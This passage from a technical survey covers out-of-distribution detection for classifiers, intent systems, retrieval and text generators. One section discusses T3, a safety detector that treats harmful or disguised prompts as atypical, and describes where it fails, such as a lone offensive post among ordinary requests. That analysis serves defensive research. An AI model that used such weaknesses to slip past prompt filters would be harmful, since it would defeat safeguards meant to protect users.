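
Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 changes of style or domain, and softmax did better on both sets of new classes. A classifier learns to use the words that help predict the label and ignore the rest. "Beautifully" suggests a positive review of a film or a restaurant, so the classifier stays confident when the subject changes. A language model predicts every word, including those that identify the subject, so a new subject raises its perplexity.

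The classifier's confidence was often justified, since it labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on its own test set. Filtering by perplexity would reject most of those reviews, along with the classifier's correct predictions for them.

### Near-perfect detection across domains

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether an encoder needs fine-tuning to detect OOD text. They used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning and treated messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as ID. Both k-NN and Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0% against six of seven other data sets and below 2% against the seventh, IMDB.

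The result reversed when they split one collection of news headlines and summaries into known and unknown categories. The table gives AUROC (%) for one change of domain, from 20 Newsgroups to RTE (sentences from news and Wikipedia), and for the unknown news categories.

| Encoder | Score | New domain | New categories, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | k-NN | 100.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretrained only | Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 55.0 |
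| Fine-tuned classifier | k-NN | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Mahalanobis | 94.5 | 87.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of the news collection form a single cluster. The class means are about 3° apart, while a typical article lies 9° from the mean of its own class. Distance can show that a text is not news, but it can hardly distinguish one kind of news from another. After one round of fine-tuning, the means are about 89° apart and a typical article lies 34° from its own mean. Articles from unknown categories then tend to fall between the clusters. But text from a new domain also falls there, closer to the known classes than before, so it becomes harder to detect.

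More fine-tuning makes this trade-off worse. On the pair with RTE, fine-tuning for ten rounds instead of one raised classification accuracy from 79.1% to 85.8% but lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 96.1% to 94.5%. An operator with enough computing power could avoid the trade-off by keeping two encoders, the original to check the domain and a fine-tuned one to predict the class.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the data sets differ in vocabulary, length and format as well as subject. When Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on examples of both ID and OOD text, it distinguished the two with an AUROC of at least 96.7% for each of their 12 changes of style or domain. They also point out that users usually know what a system is for and so seldom send it text meant for an entirely different task.

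### Two questions about a balance

Suppose a banking assistant can report the balance of an account but can't look up unpaid bills. It should answer "what's my account balance" and reject "what is the balance on my bills". Both questions are about money and use the word "balance", so an encoder tends to place them close together. If the detector accepts the second one, the assistant gives the user their account balance instead of the amount they owe.

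This pair comes from the error analysis by Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. They treated half of the intents in CLINC150's banking queries as ID and the other half as OOD, and used the last-token embedding of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC (%).

| Model | Fine-tuned on the ID intents? | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
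|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 79.3 | 82.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | No | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | No | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 96.4 | 95.8 |

With the cosine score, using the larger model lowered FPR95 from 58.7% to 20.0%, and fine-tuning the smaller one lowered it to 14.7%. Fine-tuned LLaMA correctly rejected most questions about bills, though it still accepted "what is the balance on my bills". RoBERTa accepted most of the bill questions as questions about an account.

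Liu and colleagues recommend the cosine score, although it does no better than Mahalanobis distance in half of these rows. It is clearly better with very few examples. After fine-tuning with one example per intent, it reached 90.5%, while Mahalanobis distance performed at chance. A single example is its own class mean, so every deviation from the mean is zero and the covariance cannot be estimated.

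One proposed explanation for the success of cosine similarity is that LLaMA's embeddings point in more varied directions than RoBERTa's. The average cosine between two CLINC150 queries is 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, an angle of about 2°, and 0.47 in LLaMA, about 62°. A narrow spread makes small differences harder to detect, but it can't fully explain the results. On 20 Newsgroups, cosine similarity separated out-of-distribution text with an AUROC of 99.8% using a RoBERTa-large that had not been trained for the task.

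Later results are less encouraging. Using LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters on a CLINC150 banking test, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 79.9% for Mahalanobis distance and only 53.4% for cosine in *SCOPE*, a paper on rejection thresholds. The models are too similar to explain the difference from earlier results, so the way each study splits the intents or computes the score must matter a great deal. Li and colleagues also tested Banking77, using 38 of its 77 narrow banking intents as ID and the other 39 as OOD. Mahalanobis distance reached 67.1%, and cosine fell below chance at 41.8%.

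A language model also reworded 500 of the ID questions without changing what the customer wanted. With a threshold set on ordinary ID questions, Mahalanobis distance rejected all of the reworded questions but only 18% of the questions with new intents. k-NN distance rejected 73% and 9%, respectively. Both detectors responded more strongly to unfamiliar wording than to unsupported requests, which is the opposite of what the operator needs.

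Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, built two data sets of queries that belong to a supported domain but to no supported intent. Pretrained models also did poorly on these, especially when the intents were narrow and had few examples. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) traces the problem to language models' internal patterns of activity, which largely overlap for different intents from the same data set.

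### Sending uncertain queries to a larger model

A language model given a description of each intent can compare a message's meaning with those descriptions directly. The prompt lists the intents and adds an out-of-scope option, as in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025). But using a large model for every message is slow and expensive, so *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) proposed using one only when a small classifier is uncertain. The small classifier processes each message several times with random parts of the network switched off, and sends it to the large model if the predictions vary.

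Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, replaced the repeated runs with a distance-like score:

1. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, finds the three most probable intents.
2. A detector tries to rebuild the message's embedding from a compact dictionary of training embeddings. A large error means that the message is unfamiliar.
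3. If the error exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters receives the message and descriptions of the three intents. It picks one of them or answers "out of scope".

Fine-tuning Llama for the last step needs no out-of-scope messages. For each in-scope training message, Zaera and colleagues add a copy with the correct intent removed from the list of intents, so that "out of scope" becomes the right answer.

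They tested the system on three public sets of messages to live chatbots and on 6,492 messages from their own deployed assistant. The table gives the F1 score (%), which combines precision (the share of a model's assignments to a class that are correct) and recall (the share of messages in that class that the model identifies).

| Messages sent to Llama | Public sets, no fine-tuning | Public sets, fine-tuned | Own assistant, no fine-tuning | Own assistant, fine-tuned |
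|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60.7 | 72.2 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Moderate share | 62.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Many | 62.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| All | 62.3 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 85.0 |

Fine-tuning Llama helped far more than sending it extra messages. Without fine-tuning, each increase in the share of messages sent to Llama made the deployed assistant worse. Once Llama was fine-tuned, sending it every message worked no better than sending a moderate share, so the small classifier was good enough for familiar messages.

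Recognising out-of-scope messages remained difficult. When Llama received every message sent to the deployed assistant, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8%, with precision close to 51% before and after. The system therefore rejected about 68 messages it should have handled for every 70 out-of-scope messages it caught.

Two design choices limit what Llama can correct. Llama can choose only from the small classifier's top three intents, so if the right one is ranked fourth, it could reasonably answer "out of scope". A message that closely resembles the training data may also never reach Llama. This probably happens with the question about bills, because its embedding is so close to that of the account question.

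The routed system scored only slightly higher than a stronger general model. Its best version averaged 76.1% on the public sets, while Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, averaged 74.5% when its prompt included similar training messages. Newer models may match the routed system without fine-tuning, in which case the main reasons for routing would be lower cost and shorter waiting times.

### Does a weak match mean that the documents lack the answer?

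Many assistants work from a collection of documents instead of a list of intents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the assistant searches the collection for passages similar to the question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. The search already computes the similarity between the question and the best passage. This similarity resembles a k-NN score with k = 1 and the documents as the reference bank.

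However, a collection can lack an answer because the question is off topic, or because it is on topic but asks for a fact that no document contains. Suppose a bank's collection has one page on travel-card fees in Spain and another on what to do when a cash machine keeps a card. The similarities below are invented.

| Question | Highest similarity | Is the answer in the collection? |
|---|---|---|
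| What does the travel card cost to use in Spain? | 0.78 | Yes |
| What does the travel card cost to use in Japan? | 0.76 | No |
| The machine ate my plastic, what now? | 0.48 | Yes |
| How do I make pancakes? | 0.12 | No |

A threshold of 0.3 rejects the question about pancakes and accepts the other three, including the one about Japan. A threshold above 0.76 would reject the question about Japan too, but it would also reject the question from the customer who has lost a card. The question about Japan scores high because similarity measures whether a passage and a question are about the same things, and the page on Spain covers almost everything in the question except Japan.

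Reports from working systems are consistent with this, but they mostly describe general tendencies rather than error rates. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) found that, in a tax assistant, the best-matching passage had a cosine similarity above 0.55 for most answerable questions. Lower scores tended to come from questions that were ambiguous, involved several jurisdictions, or concerned topics missing from the documents. A low score can therefore indicate an out-of-scope question, but it can also come from an ambiguous question that the documents may still answer. The finding also doesn't show how many unanswerable questions score above 0.55.

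The result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Never Come Up Empty* (2025) searched a collection of older programming questions for matches to new Stack Overflow questions. At a threshold of 0.8, 31.9% of the new questions had a match, and at 0.7, 76.5% did. All the new questions were on topic, so a system that treated "no match" as "off topic" would have mislabelled 68% of them at 0.8 and 24% at 0.7. Higher thresholds generally led to better answers, which suggests that similarity carries some information about how useful a passage is.

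Some systems also check individual words. *ByteRover* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, converts a keyword-search score s to s/(1 + s). It declares a question out of scope if important words match nothing in the collection and the converted score is below 0.85, which corresponds to s = 5.7. "Japan" would match nothing in the bank's documents, but if "travel card" matched well enough to keep the converted score above 0.85, the system would treat the question as in scope.

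For an on-topic question, the test is instead whether the passages contain enough information to answer it. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a language model checks whether the passages are sufficient for the question and lists what is missing. It is instructed to answer "insufficient" even when it could answer from its training, because the aim is to judge the passages. For the question about Japan, it should report that the country's fee is missing.

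Even a correct verdict of "insufficient" applies only to the passages that the search found. *Relevance is not enough* (2026) describes a system that answers scientific questions for the public. Its searches returned similar but unnecessary documents and missed essential ones that were worded differently, such as regulatory limits. The system therefore uses the list of missing information to search again, up to twice. If the passages are still insufficient, the collection may lack the answer, or may word it in a way that none of the searches matched.

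## How can a text generator recognise unfamiliar input?

Summarisers, translators and chat models write text instead of choosing a label. Their probabilities are a poor guide to whether the input is familiar, so most detectors for generators use the model's embeddings or compare the model with a second one.

### Why the output is hard to check

A classifier with 150 intents divides its probability among 150 answers. A generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, and many of them may be good summaries of the same article. A low probability for one summary may therefore mean only that the article can be summarised in many other ways.

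Errors also build up as the model writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text would be error-free only 37% of the time. In practice, an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because each token depends on the input and on everything written so far.

Finally, a useless output can have low perplexity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news and gave it articles from CNN. It often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Once a model has begun a stock phrase like this, each further word is easy to predict. If the phrase has four tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, its perplexity is 1.4, while a good summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5. A detector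 that rejects high perplexity would therefore reject the good summary before the useless one.

### Distances for the input and the output

Ren and colleagues adapted relative Mahalanobis distance to generators, which have no classes. They average the encoder's token vectors to get one embedding z for the input, and the decoder's token vectors to get one for the output. For the input score, they fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and a background Gaussian to those of general web text. As in the version for classifiers, the score is the distance under the background Gaussian minus the distance under the training one. They compute the output score the same way, but fit the training Gaussian to human-written summaries and the background Gaussian to what the model writes when given web text, so the background includes the model's typical failures.

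The table shows AUROC (%) for the summariser, with BBC articles as ID.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 85.1 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 65.1 | 79.9 | 99.5 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.9 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |

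Perplexity performs worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The output scores do best on these articles, probably because a failed summary looks very different from a human one. But the input score has the practical advantage that a system can compute it before generating anything.

For an English–French translator, the relative input score ranged from 79.8% to 96.9% on eight of nine OOD sets. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, it fell to 38.9%, and every other method also performed at about chance level or worse. The legal texts share more vocabulary with the training data than any other set does. But the translator handled them well, so rejecting them would have discarded good translations.

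### Deciding when to stay silent

An operator mainly wants to withhold bad output, and unfamiliar input matters only because it can warn of bad output. Ren and colleagues therefore asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the human ranking. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties.

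The correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for chat dialogues. If there are no ties, perplexity ordered about 63% and 53% of pairs of summaries correctly. The ratings cover at most 100 summaries per data set, so each correlation has a standard error of at least about 0.07. The value for dialogues is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the size of the drop is uncertain. With automatic quality measures, the correlation also fell, and it fell further the more unfamiliar the input looked.

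One method combines perplexity with the distance by converting each into a percentile rank, with the worst values ranked highest, and adding the two. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 110, so the system withholds it before a summary at the 50th and 40th, which scores 90. A linear regression fitted to a tenth of the data works about equally well.

| Score | Correlation with ratings, BBC only | Correlation with ratings, four data sets together |
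|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance hardly helps to rank summaries of BBC articles by quality. On the mixed data, it helps mainly by separating data sets that the summariser handles well from those it handles badly. A service that receives only familiar articles would therefore gain little from adding it.

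The system withheld summaries of dialogues and Reddit posts first. It kept nearly all summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total. A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary had a correlation of 0.337 on BBC articles, better than any score in the table, but it takes much more compute to run.

### Comparing a model with its former self

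Many organisations fine-tune a general language model on their own text and still have the original. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pair as a detector. The score is

score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

This is a likelihood ratio like the ones that researchers tried on images, with the base model as the background. Because both models multiply token probabilities, the score is a sum with one term per token. Suppose an organisation has fine-tuned a model on legal documents, and the two models give these probabilities to the next word:

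| Next word | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| plaintiff | 0.001 | 0.02 | +3.0 |
| whisk | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −2.3 |

Both models know ordinary English, so words that are easy to predict in any text cancel. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made.

The ratio also corrects an extreme failure of plain likelihood. With posts from 20 Newsgroups as ID and short film reviews as OOD, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored an AUROC of 0.8% with likelihood and 100% with the ratio. The posts are much longer than the reviews, and every extra token lowers the probability of a text. Length may also make this test easy for the ratio, since a long familiar post has more tokens to which the fine-tuned model can assign a higher probability than the base model does.

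The short queries of CLINC150 are a harder test. The ratio scored 91.7%, compared with 82.1% for likelihood and 98.2% for Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained with the intent labels. On SNIPS, which has only five known intents, the ratio scored 99.3% and Mahalanobis distance 97.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are many classes.

The likelihood-ratio method assumes that foreign text is ordinary language from another domain, which the base model predicts well. Spam text messages break this assumption because senders misspell words to get past filters. Both models assign low probability to the misspellings, so much of this evidence cancels out in the ratio. Likelihood alone detected this spam with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 86.6% for the ratio. On a set of company emails, the ratio did far better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for likelihood alone.

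Questions to a chat model are often too short for the ratio to work. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone scored 21.4%, far below chance, at separating mathematical problems from general reading questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer before computing the ratio. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated 60% of 50 states and gave the plainly odd answer "30". The ratio for the answer given the question scored 73.9%. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, this version scored only 39.2%, while the ratio for the answer without the question scored 90.8%. An operator would need examples of unfamiliar input to find out which version to use.

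### When the average hides the evidence

Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the pattern that makes the text unfamiliar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show this with two-token texts and two-dimensional token embeddings. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

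Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, in which a learned vector w decides how much each token counts. Token z_t gets the weight

exp(β w·z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w·z_s)

where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the direction of w. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In an ID text, the products w·z are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). In an OOD text both products are 0, so the weights are equal and the pooled vector is (0, 0). The two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart.

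The full method uses many such vectors. For each vector w, it pools the tokens of the new text, pools all the training tokens in the same way, and squares the difference between the two results along w. It then adds up these squares and treats a text with a large total as unfamiliar. If β is 0 and there are as many vectors as embedding dimensions, the total can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

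Training needs only in-distribution (ID) text and leaves the language model unchanged. It makes the differences small for ID texts and penalises short vectors to discourage the trivial solution w = 0, where every difference is zero.

The table gives the FPR95 (%) of detectors trained without any out-of-distribution text. Deep SVDD, an older method, trains a small network to gather in-distribution embeddings around one point.

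| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Summarisation, average of 4 sets | Translation, average of 8 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 77.8 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| k-NN, input | 99.4 | 60.6 | 80.3 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 92.2 | 39.7 | 80.5 |
| Deep SVDD, input | 74.2 | 27.8 | 83.1 |
| AP-OOD, input | 12.9 | 4.7 | 75.3 |
| AP-OOD, output | 29.6 | 16.3 | 70.4 |

The improvement on summarisation is large. AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 97.5% on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs without using web text as a background. Relative Mahalanobis distance, the closest rival in the 2022 study, reached 82.8% there, but this table omits it because it uses such text.

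In translation, even AP-OOD accepts 70% of the out-of-distribution sentences. Sentences give a detector less information than whole articles, and three of the eight sets are news and news discussions that may hardly differ from the training data. Perplexity is more competitive in translation than in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence allows few correct translations, so uncertainty about the next word is a sign of unfamiliar input, whereas a summariser is often uncertain simply because many summaries would be acceptable.

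They also tested a language model with 160 million parameters and no separate encoder, but not a large chat model. For a model trained on much of the web in several stages, it is unclear which text would count as in-distribution.

### Are harmful prompts untypical?

Some researchers use the same tools to block harmful requests. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that safe prompts occupy a limited region of embedding space and that attacks must leave it. Their detector, T3, therefore learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 in the main tests. It embeds each prompt with three text encoders and computes four neighbour features per encoder:

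- whether the new prompt lies closer to some safe example than that example's own k-th neighbour does
- how many safe examples this is true of
- whether any safe example lies closer to the new prompt than the prompt's k-th neighbour among the other incoming prompts
- what share of the safe examples do so

A density model or a one-class classifier, fitted to these 12 numbers for safe prompts, gives the score.

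Ganguly and colleagues describe their FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures fit the opposite convention, which measures the share of harmful prompts accepted. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but not a whole number of the safe ones.

On OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, T3 had an FPR95 of 2.0%, compared with 51.7% for the best competing safety tool. But the safe prompts in this test are instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well by telling social media posts from instructions. Including inoffensive posts from the same source would have shown how much the result depends on the posts being offensive.

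OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 still did well there for a detector trained without harmful examples. Its AUROC was 93.4%, about the same as the 93.1% of DuoGuard, a classifier trained with them.

Another concern is that the last two features depend on which other prompts arrive. When many offensive posts arrive together, each has close neighbours among the others, and no safe example is that close. A single offensive post among ordinary requests has no such neighbours, so it may look normal. Without these two features, FPR95 on four sets was between 21% and 35%, compared with less than 2% for the full method.

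Harmful prompts are atypical only for some kinds of harm. A request to write a bank message asking a customer to confirm her PIN is worded like any other writing task. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two other sets of harmful prompts, T3's AUROC was between 58% and 73%, while DuoGuard reached about 85% on both. When Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred replies in a set of rated chatbot conversations as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, every method was close to chance. The two replies often differ by only a few words, and the preferred ones contain plenty of profanity. A harmless prompt can also be atypical if its format is unusual.

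T3 detected 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as study questions, with an AUROC of 98%. Disguising a request can evidently make it unusual, though the safe prompts again came from a different source.

### Are false statements unfamiliar?

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) apply OOD scores to a model's wrong answers. They treat each generation step as classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The last layer holds a weight vector w_c for each token c, and the model's top prediction is the token with the highest logit.

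One of their scores measures how closely the current embedding points in the direction of the favourite's weight vector. The other measures how far the embedding would have to move before another token overtook the favourite:

distance to token c = (logit of the favourite − logit of c) / ‖w_favourite − w_c‖

If the top token leads by 2, the distance is 4 when the weight vectors are 0.5 apart and 1 when they are 2 apart. Softmax would give the same result in both cases. The detector divides this distance by the embedding's distance from an estimated training mean, then averages over the runner-up tokens and then over the whole answer.

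The mean embedding of a chat model's training data is hard to compute, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are most nearly equal. They derive this point from the last layer alone. If that layer has no bias terms, the point is the origin.

The table shows the AUROC (%) for separating correct from incorrect answers.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Direction score | Boundary distance |
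|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), common sense | 63.2 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2, school mathematics | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters), common sense | 58.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3, school mathematics | 76.9 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 |

The boundary distance beats perplexity in every row and adds less than a millisecond per token. It also does better than most methods that generate several answers and compare them. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

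These experiments, however, use ordinary questions rather than unfamiliar inputs, and the detector uses no training examples to judge what is familiar. It measures the model's confidence in its word choices, so it finds mistakes made with low confidence. A model may confidently repeat a popular myth that appeared thousands of times in its training data, and it may have low confidence in a true but obscure fact. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite such myths, even the better score ranks a false answer above a true one in about a third of pairs.

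## Can a detector that has seen only in-distribution data succeed?

Most of the detectors described so far learn from ID data alone but must recognise inputs unlike it. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that detectors built on a classifier cannot do this reliably, whatever the scoring formula. They are right that ID data cannot determine the best detector. But some of the errors they call irreducible may be avoidable, and a detector can be useful without being the best possible.

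### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. One trained on cars and trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.
2. A post-hoc detector receives only the classifier's features or logits, so it can't use differences that the classifier ignores.
3. Even when the features do differ, detectors measure something other than membership. A distance says how unusual the features are, and a logit score says how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.
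4. Some errors therefore remain, however one computes the score.

The first step concerns what training gives a network an incentive to learn. The network may learn more than its task requires, especially if it has many classes to separate, so we have to measure how much information it discards.

### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network classified 95% of in-distribution images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely above chance. A plot of the embeddings along their two main directions shows the dogs almost entirely overlapping the cats, though the two classes may differ in other directions. The experiment therefore shows that Mahalanobis distance fails here, but not that every score must fail.

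To estimate how much information embeddings contain for separating ID from OOD images, researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of both. They call this classifier an oracle because no real detector has such examples. They tested it with two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K. It still made errors on the hardest OOD images, which they call irreducible for any method that uses the same embeddings.

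That conclusion goes too far, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose the ID embeddings fill a ball around the origin and the OOD embeddings lie on a shell around that ball. A linear classifier then does no better than chance, while distance from the origin separates the two perfectly. Mahalanobis and k-NN distance produce curved boundaries, so the oracle's performance is not an upper bound on theirs. The oracle also uses only the last layer, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one discards. An error is irreducible only where the encoder gives ID and OOD inputs the same embeddings.

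### Which directions matter

Li, Lu and colleagues also measured how much detection suffers when the useful directions in the embeddings are unknown. They computed the principal components of the ID and OOD embeddings together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best AUROC with Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the ViTs, nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier.

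The useful components differed between OOD sets. With a small ViT, the 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An operator who doesn't know what OOD images will arrive therefore can't choose the components in advance.

Knowing the OOD data may not account for all of the 10 points, however. The partial Mahalanobis distance shows that dropping directions with little variance can also help, and this requires only ID data. The comparison also starts from unnormalized embeddings, which Müller and Hein found to be a poor choice for many networks.

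Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same kind of gap when comparing detectors fitted only to ID data with a linear classifier that had OOD labels, in 19 settings with documents, text and images. The linear classifier reached an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no ID-only detector closed the gap. In the clearest case, where the OOD class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every ID-only detector scored between 51% and 60%, while the linear classifier scored 88.2%.

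Other apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, for a detector of unfamiliar scanned documents. The test counted memos as out-of-distribution, but memos were among the classes used to train the classifier and fit the detector, so the detector ranked them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 91.1% on them, and the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

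### Uncertainty about the label

For logit scores, the argument is that a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such photographs as in-distribution data, logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A ResNet-50 was also often confident about pictures of striped patterns, which match no ImageNet class, and logit scores detected these pictures about as well as chance.

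Their language test used BART, a text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of ID pairs correctly. Logit scores accepted as ID 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, a set based on image captions, and 82.6% to 88.4% of pairs from QNLI, a set based on questions about Wikipedia. Random scores would accept 95%. SNLI differs from BART's training data in domain but uses the same three labels, so BART may well classify its pairs correctly. QNLI is better evidence because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

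Some researchers hope to avoid the confusion by isolating epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. They usually estimate it by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Li, Lu and colleagues object that with unlimited ID data the disagreement would vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian linear layer on fixed features became worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew. A flexible network might behave differently, since ID data constrain its predictions only in regions that contain ID data.

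Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the mismatch in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each detected OOD images, and again by how well each identified the error that a perfect model would avoid. The two rankings were largely different.

In their reply, *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) accept this diagnosis but propose a remedy that Li, Lu and colleagues reject. They prove that disagreement among M equally weighted models can add at most log M to the uncertainty of the combined prediction, or 1.61 nats for five models. In their test, five CIFAR-10 classifiers did not systematically disagree more on house numbers than on ID images. Aldomà and colleagues therefore want detectors to model p(x) as well, and to multiply it by the probability of the predicted label. This helped in their experiment,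 but they used an oracle in place of an estimated p(x). The result shows that knowing which inputs are ID is useful, but leaves open whether a fitted density can identify them.

### A perfect density that is not the best score

A one-dimensional example from Li, Lu and colleagues shows that even an exact p(x) can be a poor guide to whether an input is OOD. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same variance.

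| Input x | ID density | OOD density | ID density / OOD density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000015 | 2,981 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 0.02 |

The inputs −3 and 3 have the same ID density, so a density-based detector gives them the same score, even though −3 is almost certainly ID and 3 is probably OOD.

The AUROC of the density score is the probability that it correctly ranks a random ID input X and a random OOD input Y. It does so when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and normal, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 92.1%. They have the same sign with probability 0.921² + 0.079², so the AUROC is 85.5%.

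Ranking inputs by x alone, with smaller values counted as more ID-like, is correct whenever Y > X and has an AUROC of 92.1%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the density score accepts 48% of OOD inputs, while ranking by x accepts 36%.

A worse model of the ID data can therefore be a better detector. If someone mistakenly fits N(−1, 1) to the ID data, the AUROC of its density is 91.9%. As the mean moves further left, the AUROC approaches 92.1%, while the fit becomes arbitrarily bad.

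Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Gaussians that Mahalanobis distance fits to ResNet-50 embeddings. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the fit to ID data got worse and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Ding and colleagues found the opposite on DINOv2 embeddings, where better-fitting models were better detectors.

### Why the best score is a ratio

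The best score in this example is the last column of the table. Suppose a detector must accept 95% of ID inputs and as few OOD inputs as possible. Accepting a small region around x gains ID inputs in proportion to p_in(x) and admits OOD inputs in proportion to p_out(x). The cheapest way to reach 95% is to accept regions in order of gain per unit of cost, starting with the highest value of

p_in(x) / p_out(x)

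The order is the same for any other target, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. For the two bell curves, the ratio is exp(2 − 2x), which falls as x rises, so ranking by x alone is optimal.

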